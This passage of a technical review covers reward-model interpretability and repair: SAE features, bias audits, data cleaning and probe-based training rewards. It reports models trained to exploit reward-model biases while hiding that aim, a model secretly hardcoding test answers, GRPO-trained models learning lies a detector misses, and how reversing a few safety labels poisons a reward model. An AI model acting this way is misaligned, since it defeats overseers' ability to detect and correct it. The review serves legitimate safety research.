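Nadaf tested the library on two open reward models with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using about 695 preference pairs per model from the RewardBench benchmark. There were 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. In Skywork, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers for all four kinds of pair. In ArmoRM it did so earlier, at 64% to 78% on average, and the depth varied much more between pairs. The ArmoRM readings are approximate because the model computes 19 separate scores and weights them differently for each prompt, while the library uses the plain average of the 19 weight vectors.

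Attribution ranked the last MLP among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs, in both models. The swaps gave different results, although Nadaf compared the two methods on only three pairs per model, one each for helpfulness, safety and correctness. A full set of swaps takes about 30 minutes per pair, against 10 seconds for attribution. Nadaf ranked each model's 64 components by attribution and again by the effect of swapping them. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest attribution, 5.6 points, but swapping it barely changed the score, while swapping the first MLP changed it by 30.3 points.

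Nadaf's explanation is that other paths through the network can make up for a missing late component but not a missing early one. This cannot account for the last MLP, because only a rescaling step and the reward head come after it. Part of the disagreement may come from how the library handles answers of different lengths. It swaps only as many token positions as the shorter answer has. The reward head uses only the last token, so if the preferred answer is longer, the swap never reaches that token, and a swap in the last layer has no effect. The 30-point change is also suspicious because it is nearly five times the average gap between helpful and unhelpful answers, 6.4 points. The swap therefore probably produced activations unlike any the model computes in normal use.

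This experiment used six pairs and an imperfect swap, so it can't show how often attribution is misleading. It's still best to treat a large attribution as a possible cause and test it with an intervention.

### Concepts and features along the reward direction

Developers usually care more about concepts such as flattery, length or confidence than about layers. The library can compute a difference-in-means direction for such a concept and compare it with w_r. Of the six concepts Nadaf tried on Skywork, agreement was the closest to w_r, with a cosine similarity of 0.34, but this may not mean that Skywork rewards flattery. Confidence (0.26) and hedging (0.25) also lined up with w_r even though they are opposites, so the example texts for both may share some other property that Skywork rewards. When Nadaf tested flattery directly, Skywork scored answers that flatteringly agreed with a false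 claim much lower than honest corrections, though this test used only two pairs.

Nadaf also added each direction to the activations and measured the change in score. For all six concepts, the change per unit was about 2.9 times the cosine. One would expect this constant ratio if the direction was added close to the reward head, where adding it and comparing it with w_r are almost the same calculation. The steering test therefore adds little to the cosines, even though a test that changes the model's calculation should be stronger evidence.

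An SAE trained on h would split the score by feature instead:

r ≈ Σ fᵢ (w_r·dᵢ) + constant

A feature whose direction has w_r·d = 0.3 and whose strength in an answer is 4 adds 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points to the score. Developers could rank every feature by w_r·d without running the model again, then read the labels at the top and bottom of the list. Nadaf proposes this analysis but has not run it. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained SAEs on a reward model with 7 billion parameters and looked for the features most responsible for changes in its score. In the comments under the post, its author doubted that this implementation could find unwanted features across a large dataset, because it had not found all the features that affected the reward. Since then, SAFER has used SAEs to look for safety features in reward models, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse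 Autoencoder* (2025) and *SparseRM* (2025) have used them to build the reward model itself from labelled features.

### Testing a reason by editing the answer

A simpler way to check whether a reward model rewards a property is to add the property to an answer and rescore the answer. This needs no access to activations, so any method that reads them should do at least as well.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose reasons why a reward model scored one answer higher than another. A second model tested each reason by adding the property it named to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. On one reward model, the best explainer's reasons passed both tests 48% of the time, compared with 36% for reasons from GPT-4o. The same explainer's reasons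 correctly predicted which answer the reward model preferred 92% of the time, so a reason can predict a preference very well and still fail the editing tests. Some of the failures may come from the editing itself, since it is hard to remove a friendly tone, for example, without changing anything else.

In 50 pairs scored by another model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues found six preferences that had little to do with quality. They included padding, restating the user's details, and adding related uses the user had not asked about. The model also scored polished wording, such as "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%", above a plainer sentence with the same content.

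In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) also had a language model propose possible biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) instead ranked one-token answers to a single question by the scores they received from each of ten reward models. The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer.

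Results from one reward model may be reversed in another. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths problems with a wrong answer of about 184 words and two versions of a correct one, 171 and 477 words long. An older model chose the correct answer far more often when it was long. Several newer models chose it less often when it was long, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure". Adding that phrase to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

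### What the annotators rewarded

Many of these preferences start in the data, where a developer can look for them before training a reward model. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this for seven preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They used a separate OpenAI model to turn each answer into a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. An SAE then split the difference into 32 features, of which about four were active for a typical pair. The SAE was not given a reward model's activations, so its features describe how the answers in a dataset differ.

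GPT-5 labelled each feature after reading five pairs in which it was strong. To check a label, a smaller model read 300 other pairs and judged which answer had the property. The team kept only features whose strength correlated significantly with these judgements. They then estimated how each feature was related to the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

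A large β means the feature predicts the choice even between answers of equal length. The team converted β into a change in the win rate to make it easier to interpret.

In LMArena, where the public votes on chatbots' answers, refusing a request had the largest effect, lowering an answer's win rate by 31 points. Most of the pairs behind this effect compared a proper refusal of a toxic request with an unsafe answer, and users chose the unsafe one. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, answering a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets, and a reward model trained on both is trained on contradictory preferences. Expressing uncertainty also lowered the win rate in HH-RLHF by 14 points. A reward model could learn from this to penalize any admission of doubt, much like the five that Fein and colleagues tested.

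Some effects are hard to interpret without reading the examples. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability had nothing to do with the prompts, so the annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves on the political centre or left. But a reward model might learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including where the user asks about it.

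A reward model can only learn preferences about things that vary between the answers in its dataset. Annotators for both PRISM and Community Alignment were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and varied mostly in tone, style and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately different values, which differed in content. Developers can check how the answers differ before they pay anyone to label the pairs.

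The features predicted choices with an AUROC of 0.67, against 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same data, so they miss much of what a reward model can learn. Movva and colleagues also acknowledge that the features may not cause the annotators' choices. This matters less to a developer, because a reward model can learn a correlation whatever its cause. They tested this for refusals by reversing the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then training a reward model on the changed data. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), with no measurable loss elsewhere. This is good evidence that the original labels on these pairs had taught the reward model to prefer unsafe answers.

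Test data can also contain shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark, for features that predict the preferred answer. In the safety section, an apologetic refusal predicted the label every time it occurred. The maths section rewarded a teacherly opening over correctness, and markdown headers mattered in the factuality section. A reward model with the same biases would score higher on the benchmark than it should.

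### Labels that fit the wrong property

The texts used to label an SAE feature may share more than one property, so the label may name the wrong one. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues had this problem in early work on small language models trained to write positive text. GPT-4 labelled 21 of 50 features in one trained model as detecting opinions or reviews about films. It gave similar labels to 13 of 50 features in the original model, before this training. All the sample texts were film reviews, so a feature for negative opinions of any kind would have looked like one for negative film reviews.

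The same thing can happen with a more consequential label. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, collected 1,000 pieces of model reasoning with high rewards and 1,000 with low rewards, then trained an SAE on the activations. A small subset of its features split the two groups into clean clusters, and these could easily be mistaken for features for good reasoning.

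The team then tried to separate the groups without the model's activations. A classifier based only on words and phrases reached an AUROC of 0.75 on unseen texts. Using only the text's length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether the final answer was boxed gave an average AUROC of 0.70, though this varied widely between splits of the data. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the others. The features mostly tracked whether the model had finished its answer. An SAE trained on ordinary text found no feature that separated the groups, so the clean clusters were also largely due to training the SAE and choosing its features on the same 2,000 texts.

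A feature, like a probe, needs these controls before anyone names it "good reasoning" or "honesty". Editing the answer also tests the label. If completing an unfinished answer raises the score while the reasoning stays equally bad, the label "good reasoning" is wrong.

### Finding a learned bias in the trained model

A model may learn to exploit an unnoticed flaw in the reward model used to train it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied whether investigators could discover this after training. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when it knew users would not want it.

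The researchers trained the model in two stages. It first read synthetic documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It then trained on conversations that exploited 47 of the biases. The model also exploited the other five, so it had learned the general aim of exploiting such biases as well as the individual tricks. The researchers also trained it to hide this aim.

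Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found out. Two teams could use SAEs and soon came across features related to reward model bias. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), also from Anthropic, helps explain why these were easy to find, because such features were active on all of the model's replies, whatever the topic. The third team had no SAEs, but it could search the training data and write the beginning of the model's reply. It started a reply with a supposedly private plan that listed things not to mention, and the model continued by stating its hidden aim. The fourth team could only hold ordinary conversations with the model and did not find the problem.

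SAEs were therefore sufficient to find the objective but not necessary. When the researchers, who already knew the objective, later compared eight techniques, SAEs and data analysis worked best. A keyword search only helps someone who already suspects what to search for, while an SAE feature labelled as reward model bias can turn up when nobody is looking for it. Both techniques benefited because the researchers had trained the model on documents that explicitly described the biases. An objective that a model picks up gradually from flawed rewards might leave no such text to find and no such clear feature. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have released a copy of the model with its data, so others can try their own methods on it.

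A larger comparison was less favourable to SAEs. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours across 56 models and replaced the human teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tool raised the rate to 58% by having a second model write many varied opening texts for the model under investigation to continue.

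SAEs did help in individual cases. With a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent's success rose from 1 attempt in 16 to 8 in 16 once it could see features about AI governance, though three other tools reached 14 or 15. Another model secretly hardcoded its answers to tests, and the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. Despite this clue, the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have followed it up, so the low scores partly reflect the agent's limits.

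How much the tools helped also depended heavily on the training method. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had only light training against confessing, tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40% to 47%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. The Claude model in the original audit had also learned about its biases from documents, which probably made it one of the easier cases for SAEs.

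## Correcting a reward model through its features and its data

A developer who finds that a reward model favours padding or unsafe answers can repair it in two ways. They can rebuild the scoring head on SAE features, so that a person can read and change each feature's weight. Or they can use features to find the preference pairs that caused the bias, relabel or remove them, and retrain the reward model.

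### A scoring head that reads features

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, describes SARM, a reward model built from Llama-3 language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

They first trained an SAE on about a billion tokens of web text. They recorded activations halfway through the network, and only at the last token of each sentence, because a reward model has to judge whole answers rather than single words. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the SAE has 65,536 features, keeps the 192 strongest for each activation and sets the others to zero.

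They then removed the upper half of the language model and attached the SAE's encoder, the part that calculates the feature strengths, to the middle layer. The score is a weighted sum of those strengths at the answer's last token:

r = Σ wᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and wᵢ is its weight. The team trained this model on about 80,000 preference pairs with the usual objective, adjusting the feature weights and the remaining layers but not the encoder. The team then used GPT-4o to label the features from texts on which they were active.

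An ordinary reward model's score can only be approximated as a sum of features. *IR³* (2026) reduces the error by training its SAE to be especially accurate along the direction that sets the reward. SARM's sum is exact because its head receives only features, but it can have up to 192 terms for one answer. Training also changes the layers below the encoder, so a feature may respond to something different than it did in the original language model. The labels therefore have to come from the finished reward model, as SARM's did.

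On RewardBench 2, the larger SARM scored 73.6, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and the Skywork reward model at 71.8. It has 4.3 billion parameters and Skywork has 7.5 billion. Most of its lead over Skywork came from the Ties category, one of six, which covers prompts with several equally good answers (79.6 against 71.7). It scored lower than Skywork on safety (91.3 against 94.2) and slightly lower on factuality.

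Replacing the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the overall score to 68.4, so the SAE's training helped. But the team did not report results for an ordinary scoring head on the same half of the network, which would show whether using readable features reduces accuracy.

### Changing one weight

Suppose a toy reward model has two features, safety (weight 0.5) and length (weight 0.4). Answer A is longer and answer B is safer.

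| | Safety | Length | Score, length weight 0.4 | Score, length weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2 | 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3 |
| Answer B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 | 1.5 + 0.05 = 1.55 |

A wins at first. Cutting the length weight to 0.1 makes B win without retraining, but it also changes comparisons in which length was a good sign. Suppose another user asks for full instructions. A complete answer has a safety value of 2.0 and a length value of 3.0, while an answer that stops halfway has values of 2.5 and 1.0. The complete answer wins by 2.2 to 1.65 before the edit and loses by 1.3 to 1.35 after it.

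SARM's developers tried such an edit on a safety feature, the one most closely associated with preferred answers in the safety part of RM-Bench, another benchmark. They multiplied the feature's weight by a constant and scored the answers in RewardBench 2 again. The preferred answers to safety prompts got higher scores, while the distribution of scores for all other answers hardly changed.

This confirms that the feature is active mainly where it should be. It is weaker evidence that the reward model's judgement improved, because the team reported how the scores shifted, not how often the safer answer scored higher. The "other answers" also combined rejected answers to safety prompts with answers to every other kind of prompt, so a rise in the rejected answers' scores could be hard to see.

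These edits rely on the feature's label. GPT-4o rated the consistency of each SARM feature's texts from 1 to 5, but some labels are still imprecise. A feature labelled as ethical considerations is also active on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Raising its weight to encourage ethical answers would also reward this closing line. Another feature with a positive weight is labelled as calculations and programming, and one of its sample texts ends in a boxed result. It may partly track whether an answer is finished, like the features that Nagilla and colleagues examined.

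Even with a correct label, someone has to choose the new weight. One option is to ask the people whose preferences the model is supposed to represent. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model give reasons for choosing one option over another. They condensed the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. After each choice, participants saw what the preference model had inferred about them and could correct it.

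In two preregistered experiments with about 450 people each, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, using the named dimensions improved predictions of new choices, and the participants' corrections improved them further. Neither experiment used chatbot answers, for which the named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. An editor would therefore be unable to adjust most of what distinguishes two chatbot answers.

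### When a bias and a useful signal share a feature

Developers can also edit features in a reward model that has an ordinary scoring head. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited features to reduce a reward model's preference for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. To find the features, they had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and then remove the markup without changing the words. They looked for SAE features that were consistently stronger in the Markdown versions and set the top ten to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. The model's later layers then worked with the altered activations.

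They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which varies formatting separately from correctness. When the wrong answer had the better formatting, average accuracy rose by 7.3 points. When the correct answer had the better formatting, accuracy fell by 5.1 points, as one would expect after removing a shortcut. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point on pairs with identical formatting, which give the fairest measure of the harm done by the correction.

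A simpler method, subtracting the difference in mean activations between the Markdown and plain-text versions, did much worse. It reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. This is a rare case of SAE features beating a simple direction, but the simple method was crude. It subtracted the full difference at every chosen layer, so later subtractions may have removed formatting information that was already gone. A smaller correction at a single layer would be a stronger baseline.

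Switching off features can remove something useful. Sun and colleagues saw this when they took the ten features they had found in Skywork and switched them off in a reward model from the Tulu 3 project.

| Tulu reward model | Correct answer better formatted | Same formatting | Wrong answer better formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| Without ten features chosen on Tulu | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
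| Without ten features chosen on Skywork | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% |

Using Skywork's features removed far more of the bias, but accuracy also fell by ten points on pairs with identical formatting, which the loss of a formatting shortcut can't explain. Sun and colleagues suggest that the Tulu model also used these features to judge clarity or structure. A developer should therefore choose the features on the reward model being repaired, and test the edit on pairs where the bias favours neither answer.

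Searching by label alone would have missed some of these features. GPT-4o-mini had labeled one of them as references to data structures and functions in programming, but the sample texts show that it responds to the symbols for bold and italics. Sun and colleagues found it because they started from a controlled change in the text. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a related method that uses SAE features to detect and correct unstable preferences without retraining the reward model.

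### Whether the trained model improves

The results for SARM and SteerRM are all scores of the reward models themselves, and these scores may improve without any improvement in the models trained with them. *SparseRM*, also published at AAAI in March 2026, tested both the reward model and the models trained with it.

SparseRM leaves the language model unchanged and reads the activation of an answer's last token at one layer. To choose its features, it counts how often each SAE feature is active on preferred and on rejected answers, and keeps the 128 most typical of each. It then projects the activation onto the directions of these 256 features and passes the results to a small network that calculates the score. Only this network needs training, and it has roughly 130,000 weights, under 1% of the number that the competing reward models train.

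SparseRM's small network is not linear, so it lacks the single weight per feature that a developer can edit in SARM. The 256 labels would show what information the score can depend on, but not whether a given feature raises or lowers it.

The following results are for Gemma-2-9B. The first three columns give the reward model's accuracy on preference pairs. The last column gives a language model's accuracy on safety pairs after it was trained using the reward model.

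| Input to the scoring network | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness | Trained model, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% | not reported |
| SparseRM's chosen directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% | 79.9% |
| The whole activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% | 78.7% |

Choosing the directions carefully added only one to three points of accuracy over random directions, so most of the accuracy came from the activation rather than the meaning of the features. The network that took the whole activation as input did as well as SparseRM or slightly better.

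The order was reversed for the trained models. Gemma wrote one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, and the reward model discarded any pair in which the incorrect answer scored higher. Gemma then trained on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Gemma reached 78.1% on the safety test without a reward model to filter the pairs, so SparseRM added 1.8 points. The SparseRM team thinks its advantage over the whole activation comes from distribution shift. Gemma's own answers differed from the reward model's training data, but less along the chosen directions than across the whole activation.

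That explanation is plausible, but the 1.2-point difference is only 12 of the safety test's 1,000 pairs, and the team reported the best of five training rounds. The gain from filtering was larger on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, from 73.4% to 79.5%, though a standard reward model also reached 77.9%. The safety test checked which of two existing answers the model gave a higher probability and did not examine the answers it would write itself.

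Filtering is also an easy test for a reward model. Gemma trained on pairs that SparseRM had selected but was never rewarded for raising SparseRM's score, so the experiment can't show whether a reward built on chosen features is harder to hack.

### Using features to find bad preference pairs

Repairing the data avoids having to edit a trained reward model. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried this on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on the pairs, then trained an SAE on each reward model's activations.

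For each feature, they added up its strength at the ends of sentences, separately for the preferred answers (h⁺) and the rejected ones (h⁻). The feature's safety score is

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A positive s means that the feature is stronger in preferred answers. GPT-4o read sample texts for the features with the highest and lowest scores and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The team kept 32 features that received a 5.

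They used these features to score every preference pair. For each answer, they added the strengths of the features with positive s, subtracted those with negative s, and divided by the number of tokens. The pair's score is the preferred answer's result minus the rejected answer's. Suppose the safe features in a 20-token refusal total 30 and the unsafe ones total 2, so its result is (30 − 2) / 20 = 1.4. In a 40-token harmful answer, the safe features total 4 and the unsafe ones 44, so its result is (4 − 44) / 40 = −1. If the annotator preferred the refusal, the pair scores 1.4 − (−1) = 2.4. If they preferred the harmful answer, it scores −2.4, which suggests a labelling mistake.

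To test whether the scores identify the pairs that matter for safety, Shi and colleagues damaged the data by reversing the labels of the highest-scoring pairs. In a separate test, they tried to improve the data by removing the lowest-scoring pairs. Each time, they trained a new reward model and tested it on RewardBench. The table gives results for the smaller model, including a comparison method that ranks pairs by the gap between the reward model's own scores.

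| Change to the data | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Reverse 5% at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Reverse 5%, chosen by reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Reverse 5%, chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| Remove 4% at random | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| Remove 4%, chosen by reward gap | 92.8 | 88.8 |
| Remove 4%, chosen by safety features | 94.2 | 90.8 |

The features were very good at finding pairs whose reversal harms only safety. Reversing 0.5% of the labels, about 510 pairs, lowered the safety score to 83.1 and left the chat score almost unchanged. Somebody with access to the preference data could do the same damage, and a test of general quality would not reveal it.

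The improvement from cleaning was much smaller. Removing 4% of the pairs raised the safety score by 1.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one, with no loss on chat. But 4% was the best of five removal rates on that same test, and the smaller model gained only about one point at the other four. Removing random pairs moved the smaller model's score by up to a point in either direction, so some of the gain may be due to chance. Asking GPT-4o-mini to rank the pairs directly, without features, produced almost no gain at the same removal rate.

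Cleaning can only help much if the labels are bad. Shi and colleagues started with safety data that already gave a score above 92. The LMArena votes that Movva and colleagues relabelled were much worse, and relabelling them produced a far larger gain. Both results are about reward models, and neither team reported training a language model with rewards from a model trained on the repaired data.

Both teams checked their feature labels against human judgments. Shi and colleagues had human annotators rate 500 random features for relevance to safety. GPT-4o gave the same rating for over 80% of them and was never more than two points away. Movva and colleagues compared their features with the reasons that annotators had written for their choices. In 60% of 5,000 pairs, at least one active feature matched the written reason, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside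 researchers also found all 47 features they reviewed interpretable and 41 helpful.

These checks show that the feature labels are reasonably accurate, but a safety-relevant feature may still be a poor guide to which pairs to remove. Some of the lowest-scoring pairs in the SAFER data are real mistakes, such as one where the annotator preferred advice on rigging an online vote. Others teach the reward model not to refuse harmless requests. In one, a user asked how to "poison the atmosphere in a story". The preferred answer gave writing advice, and the rejected one refused to help with poisoning living beings. The pair got a negative score because the refusal contained more of the "safe" features.

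In another pair, the user wanted to make an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use, and the annotator preferred the helpful answer to a refusal. This pair scored −3.94, lower than the −2.28 for a pair whose preferred answer explained how to misuse someone's personal information without getting caught, so the cleaning method would remove the harmless pair first. Removing many such pairs could produce a reward model that favours needless refusals.

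Preference pairs are at least easy to inspect. Removing 4% of this dataset would remove about 4,100 pairs, and the developer could read a few hundred of them to estimate how many are labelling mistakes and how many are useful corrections of excessive caution. The developer could then keep the useful pairs, whereas changing a feature's weight affects every answer in which the feature is active.

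## Using internal signals as a reward during training

Besides repairing the reward model, which scores finished answers, developers can add a probe's reading to the training objective, so that a model earns less reward when the probe detects flattery or deception. The usual objection is that the model may learn to evade the probe without changing its behaviour. In experiments since 2024, some models have done this and others have become less flattering or deceptive, depending largely on which network the probe reads and how its score is used in training.

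### Subtracting a probe's score

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. Preference training can make this worse, perhaps because raters tend to like answers that agree with them. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe to recognise sycophancy in a reward model's activations and changed the reward to

new reward = R − λS

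R is the reward model's score for an answer. S is the probe's raw score, which is positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others. The number λ sets how much the probe counts, and it must account for the unrelated scales of R and S. Papadatos and Freedman had a language model write 32 comments on each of a set of poems, measured how much R and S varied among the comments, and chose λ so that λS varied three-quarters as much as R. If R typically varies by 2 points and S by 5, λ is 0.75 × 2 / 5 = 0.3. The combined reward, R − λS, is then 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 for a flattering comment with R = 4 and S = 5, and 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.5 for a franker one with R = 3 and S = −5.

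They tested the new reward on 300 poems. Each prompt said that the user liked the poem, said that the user disliked it, or gave no opinion. The model wrote up to 32 comments for each prompt, and they selected the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 then judged how far the user's stated opinion swayed the feedback. As the number of comments grew, the selected ones became more sycophantic under the original reward and less sycophantic under the new one. The new reward is therefore better at ranking existing answers by how sycophantic they are. But the test didn't change the model's weights, so the model had no chance to adapt to the probe.

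### Reward, loss term or label

Developers can use a probe's score to train a model's weights in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as a reward or penalty, like a reward model's score, and the algorithm receives only that number. If the developer adds the score to the loss instead, the algorithm calculates how each weight affects the probe's reading and changes the weights to lower that reading. This gives the algorithm much more detailed information, including ways to lower the reading without changing the text. Developers can also use the probe only before training, to label preference pairs.

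Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a probe both to label training data and as a loss term on Gemma-3-1B, a very small model that had not been through safety training. To create the labelled data, they had the model write five replies to each toxic comment, then paired the replies the probe scored as least and most toxic for direct preference optimisation. This reduced the share of toxic replies from 23% to 14%. Using labels from an ordinary text classifier instead reduced it to 11%, which is unsurprising because toxicity is visible in the text.

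Adding the probe to the loss had a much smaller effect. Training on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the probe and to 35% with it. That difference is three replies out of 100, from a single training run, so it may be due to chance.

The case for using a probe is stronger for lies, since raters often can't see them. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built 65,000 examples in which a model knows something awkward, such as a fault in a company's app, and a user asks about it. Each example has a truthful and a deceptive reply. The lie detector was a linear probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Simulated raters gave 1 point to the truth, 2 to a lie the detector missed and −1 to a lie it caught, so a model that could evade the detector still scored highest by lying.

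The outcome depended on the training algorithm. Models trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses a fixed set of answers, deceived users less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. The other algorithm, GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method in which the model samples a group of answers to each prompt and learns from how their rewards compare. With GRPO, the deception rate jumped above 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies.

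If a detector catches 70% of lies, an average lie scores 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, compared with 1 point for telling the truth. Lying indiscriminately would therefore have lowered a model's score, so the deceptive models must have learned which lies the detector missed. They could do this because they tried many answers and received a score for each.

A strong drift penalty prevented this. At a detection rate of about 70%, strengthening the penalty brought deception towards zero, while weakening it produced models that told undetected lies about 90% of the time. The penalty helps because it keeps the model close to its starting point, Llama, which had already been trained to be honest. It would not help with a model that started out deceptive.

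### The case for leaving internal signals out of training

The best-known argument against using internal signals as a reward comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He argues that developers should train only on a model's outputs, never on how it arrived at them or on any tool that analyses that process. Developers use these tools to detect misbehaviour. Training on them teaches the model to defeat them, so developers can no longer see the model's reasoning where they most need to.

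He also explains why early results can mislead. A model under light pressure usually stops the bad behaviour, because stopping is the easiest way to avoid the penalty. Fooling the monitor earns more reward but is harder to discover, so it appears only after more training. A developer who stops at the first good result may conclude that the method is safe and scale it up. His main evidence is OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reported that penalising bad thoughts in a model's written reasoning mostly taught it to hide its intent.

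Mowshowitz extends the rule to indirect pressure. If a monitor flags some cheating and the developer repairs the training task that allowed it, the cheats that the monitor can't detect remain, so the repair slightly favours models that cheat in those ways. Discarding a model because a probe flagged it has the same effect. He concedes that pressure of this kind is very hard to avoid, and he thinks developers have an incentive to apply it, because they get a better-looking model now while much of the harm falls on other people later.

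The argument against training on an internal signal is strongest when that signal is also the only way to check the model. It is weaker when a developer can fit a new probe after training, an option that doesn't exist for written reasoning that has stopped being informative. Training on outputs has the same problem, because a model can learn to produce answers that merely look good. But developers already know to distrust such answers, whereas a corrupted lie detector would give them false confidence.

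*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, a 2026 essay, accepts the argument against using internal signals as a reward for language models as developers usually train them, but proposes the human brain as a possible exception. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain reads a belief and turns it into a reward. Yet people can't easily change the belief to make the feeling go away, because beliefs are updated by evidence, and reward updates only desires. The training signal therefore never directly changes the beliefs it is based on.

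The author later added that if such a system happens upon a deceptive plan that doesn't set off the detector, the reward will still teach it to repeat the plan. Keeping the detector's input out of reach prevents the system from learning to manipulate that input, but not from learning plans the detector misses. Language models don't store beliefs in a separate component, but developers can get some of the same protection by running the probe on a different network from the one they are training.

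### RLFR: rewards read from a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used internal signals as a reward in a method they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). The "features" are properties that probes detect, and the method doesn't use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The researchers wanted to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims that the model presents as fact, in long answers by Gemma-3-12B. Checking such claims normally takes a stronger model with web search, which is too expensive to do for every answer in a training run.

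The team collected Gemma's answers to questions from a set of about 20,000, on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the checkable claims in each answer and searched the web to label them as supported or not. It also graded Gemma's attempts to correct its false claims. The team trained four attention probes on these labels.

| Probe | What it reads | What it estimates |
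|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Each token of the answer | Whether the token belongs to the same checkable claim as the previous one |
| Classification | One whole claim | The probability that the claim is false |
| Retraction | A reply that withdraws a claim | Whether the reply identifies the error and admits uncertainty |
| Correction | A reply that replaces a claim | Whether the reply identifies the error and gives a true replacement |

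The localisation and classification probes find suspicious claims. For each one, the system opens a separate conversation and asks the model to keep the claim, retract it or correct it. The model writes its reply, and training then rewards the reply with

reward = probe score × legibility × relevance

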